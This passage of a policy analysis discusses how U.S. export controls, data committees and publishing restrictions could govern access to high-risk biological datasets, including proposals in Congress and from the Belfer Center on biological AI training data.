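A trusted research environment might avoid some deemed exports, because a researcher who runs code on the data and receives only summary statistics may never receive the controlled information. But those statistics could themselves be controlled if they revealed how to make the virus more infectious. The laboratory could also publish its main findings and restrict only the underlying dataset, so that everyone on the team could discuss the findings freely.

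The workshop paper does not discuss export licences. Without some coordination, scientists could need permission from both a data committee, which would look at their identity and project, and BIS, which would look at their citizenship. BIS could solve this with a licence exception for users the committee has approved. Otherwise, some laboratories might keep foreign researchers off these projects to avoid the paperwork, as some satellite companies did.

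Restrictions on publishing could have a similar effect without any new data levels. *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* (Science, May 2026) reported that parts of NIH were privately telling grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, even if all the work took place in the United States. If a university accepts such a condition for national security reasons, it may have to check whether the research still qualifies for the exclusion.

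### Proposals in Congress and from the Belfer Center

Pannu (2025) asked Congress in December 2025 to have the White House's science office draft a "targeted framework for biological data controls". In June 2026, members of both chambers introduced legislation that would designate biological data as a strategic national resource.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues went further in August, calling for a central federal office to set common standards for biological datasets, with quicker access for accredited researchers. They also want a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose what kinds of biological data they used. In their view, Congress should authorise reviews of foreign access to high-risk datasets, and the Commerce Department should consider export controls on some biological training data. They acknowledge that scientists do not fully understand which data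 create which risks, but see this as a reason to act early.

If Commerce listed a type of training data directly, laboratories would no longer have to work out whether the data were "required" for a particular virus. The boundary would be clearer, but more conversations with foreign colleagues could need a licence. The listing would not apply to data that a laboratory had already published, unless BIS made an exception, as it has for some encryption software. A data-level law, by contrast, could stop a laboratory from publishing the data.
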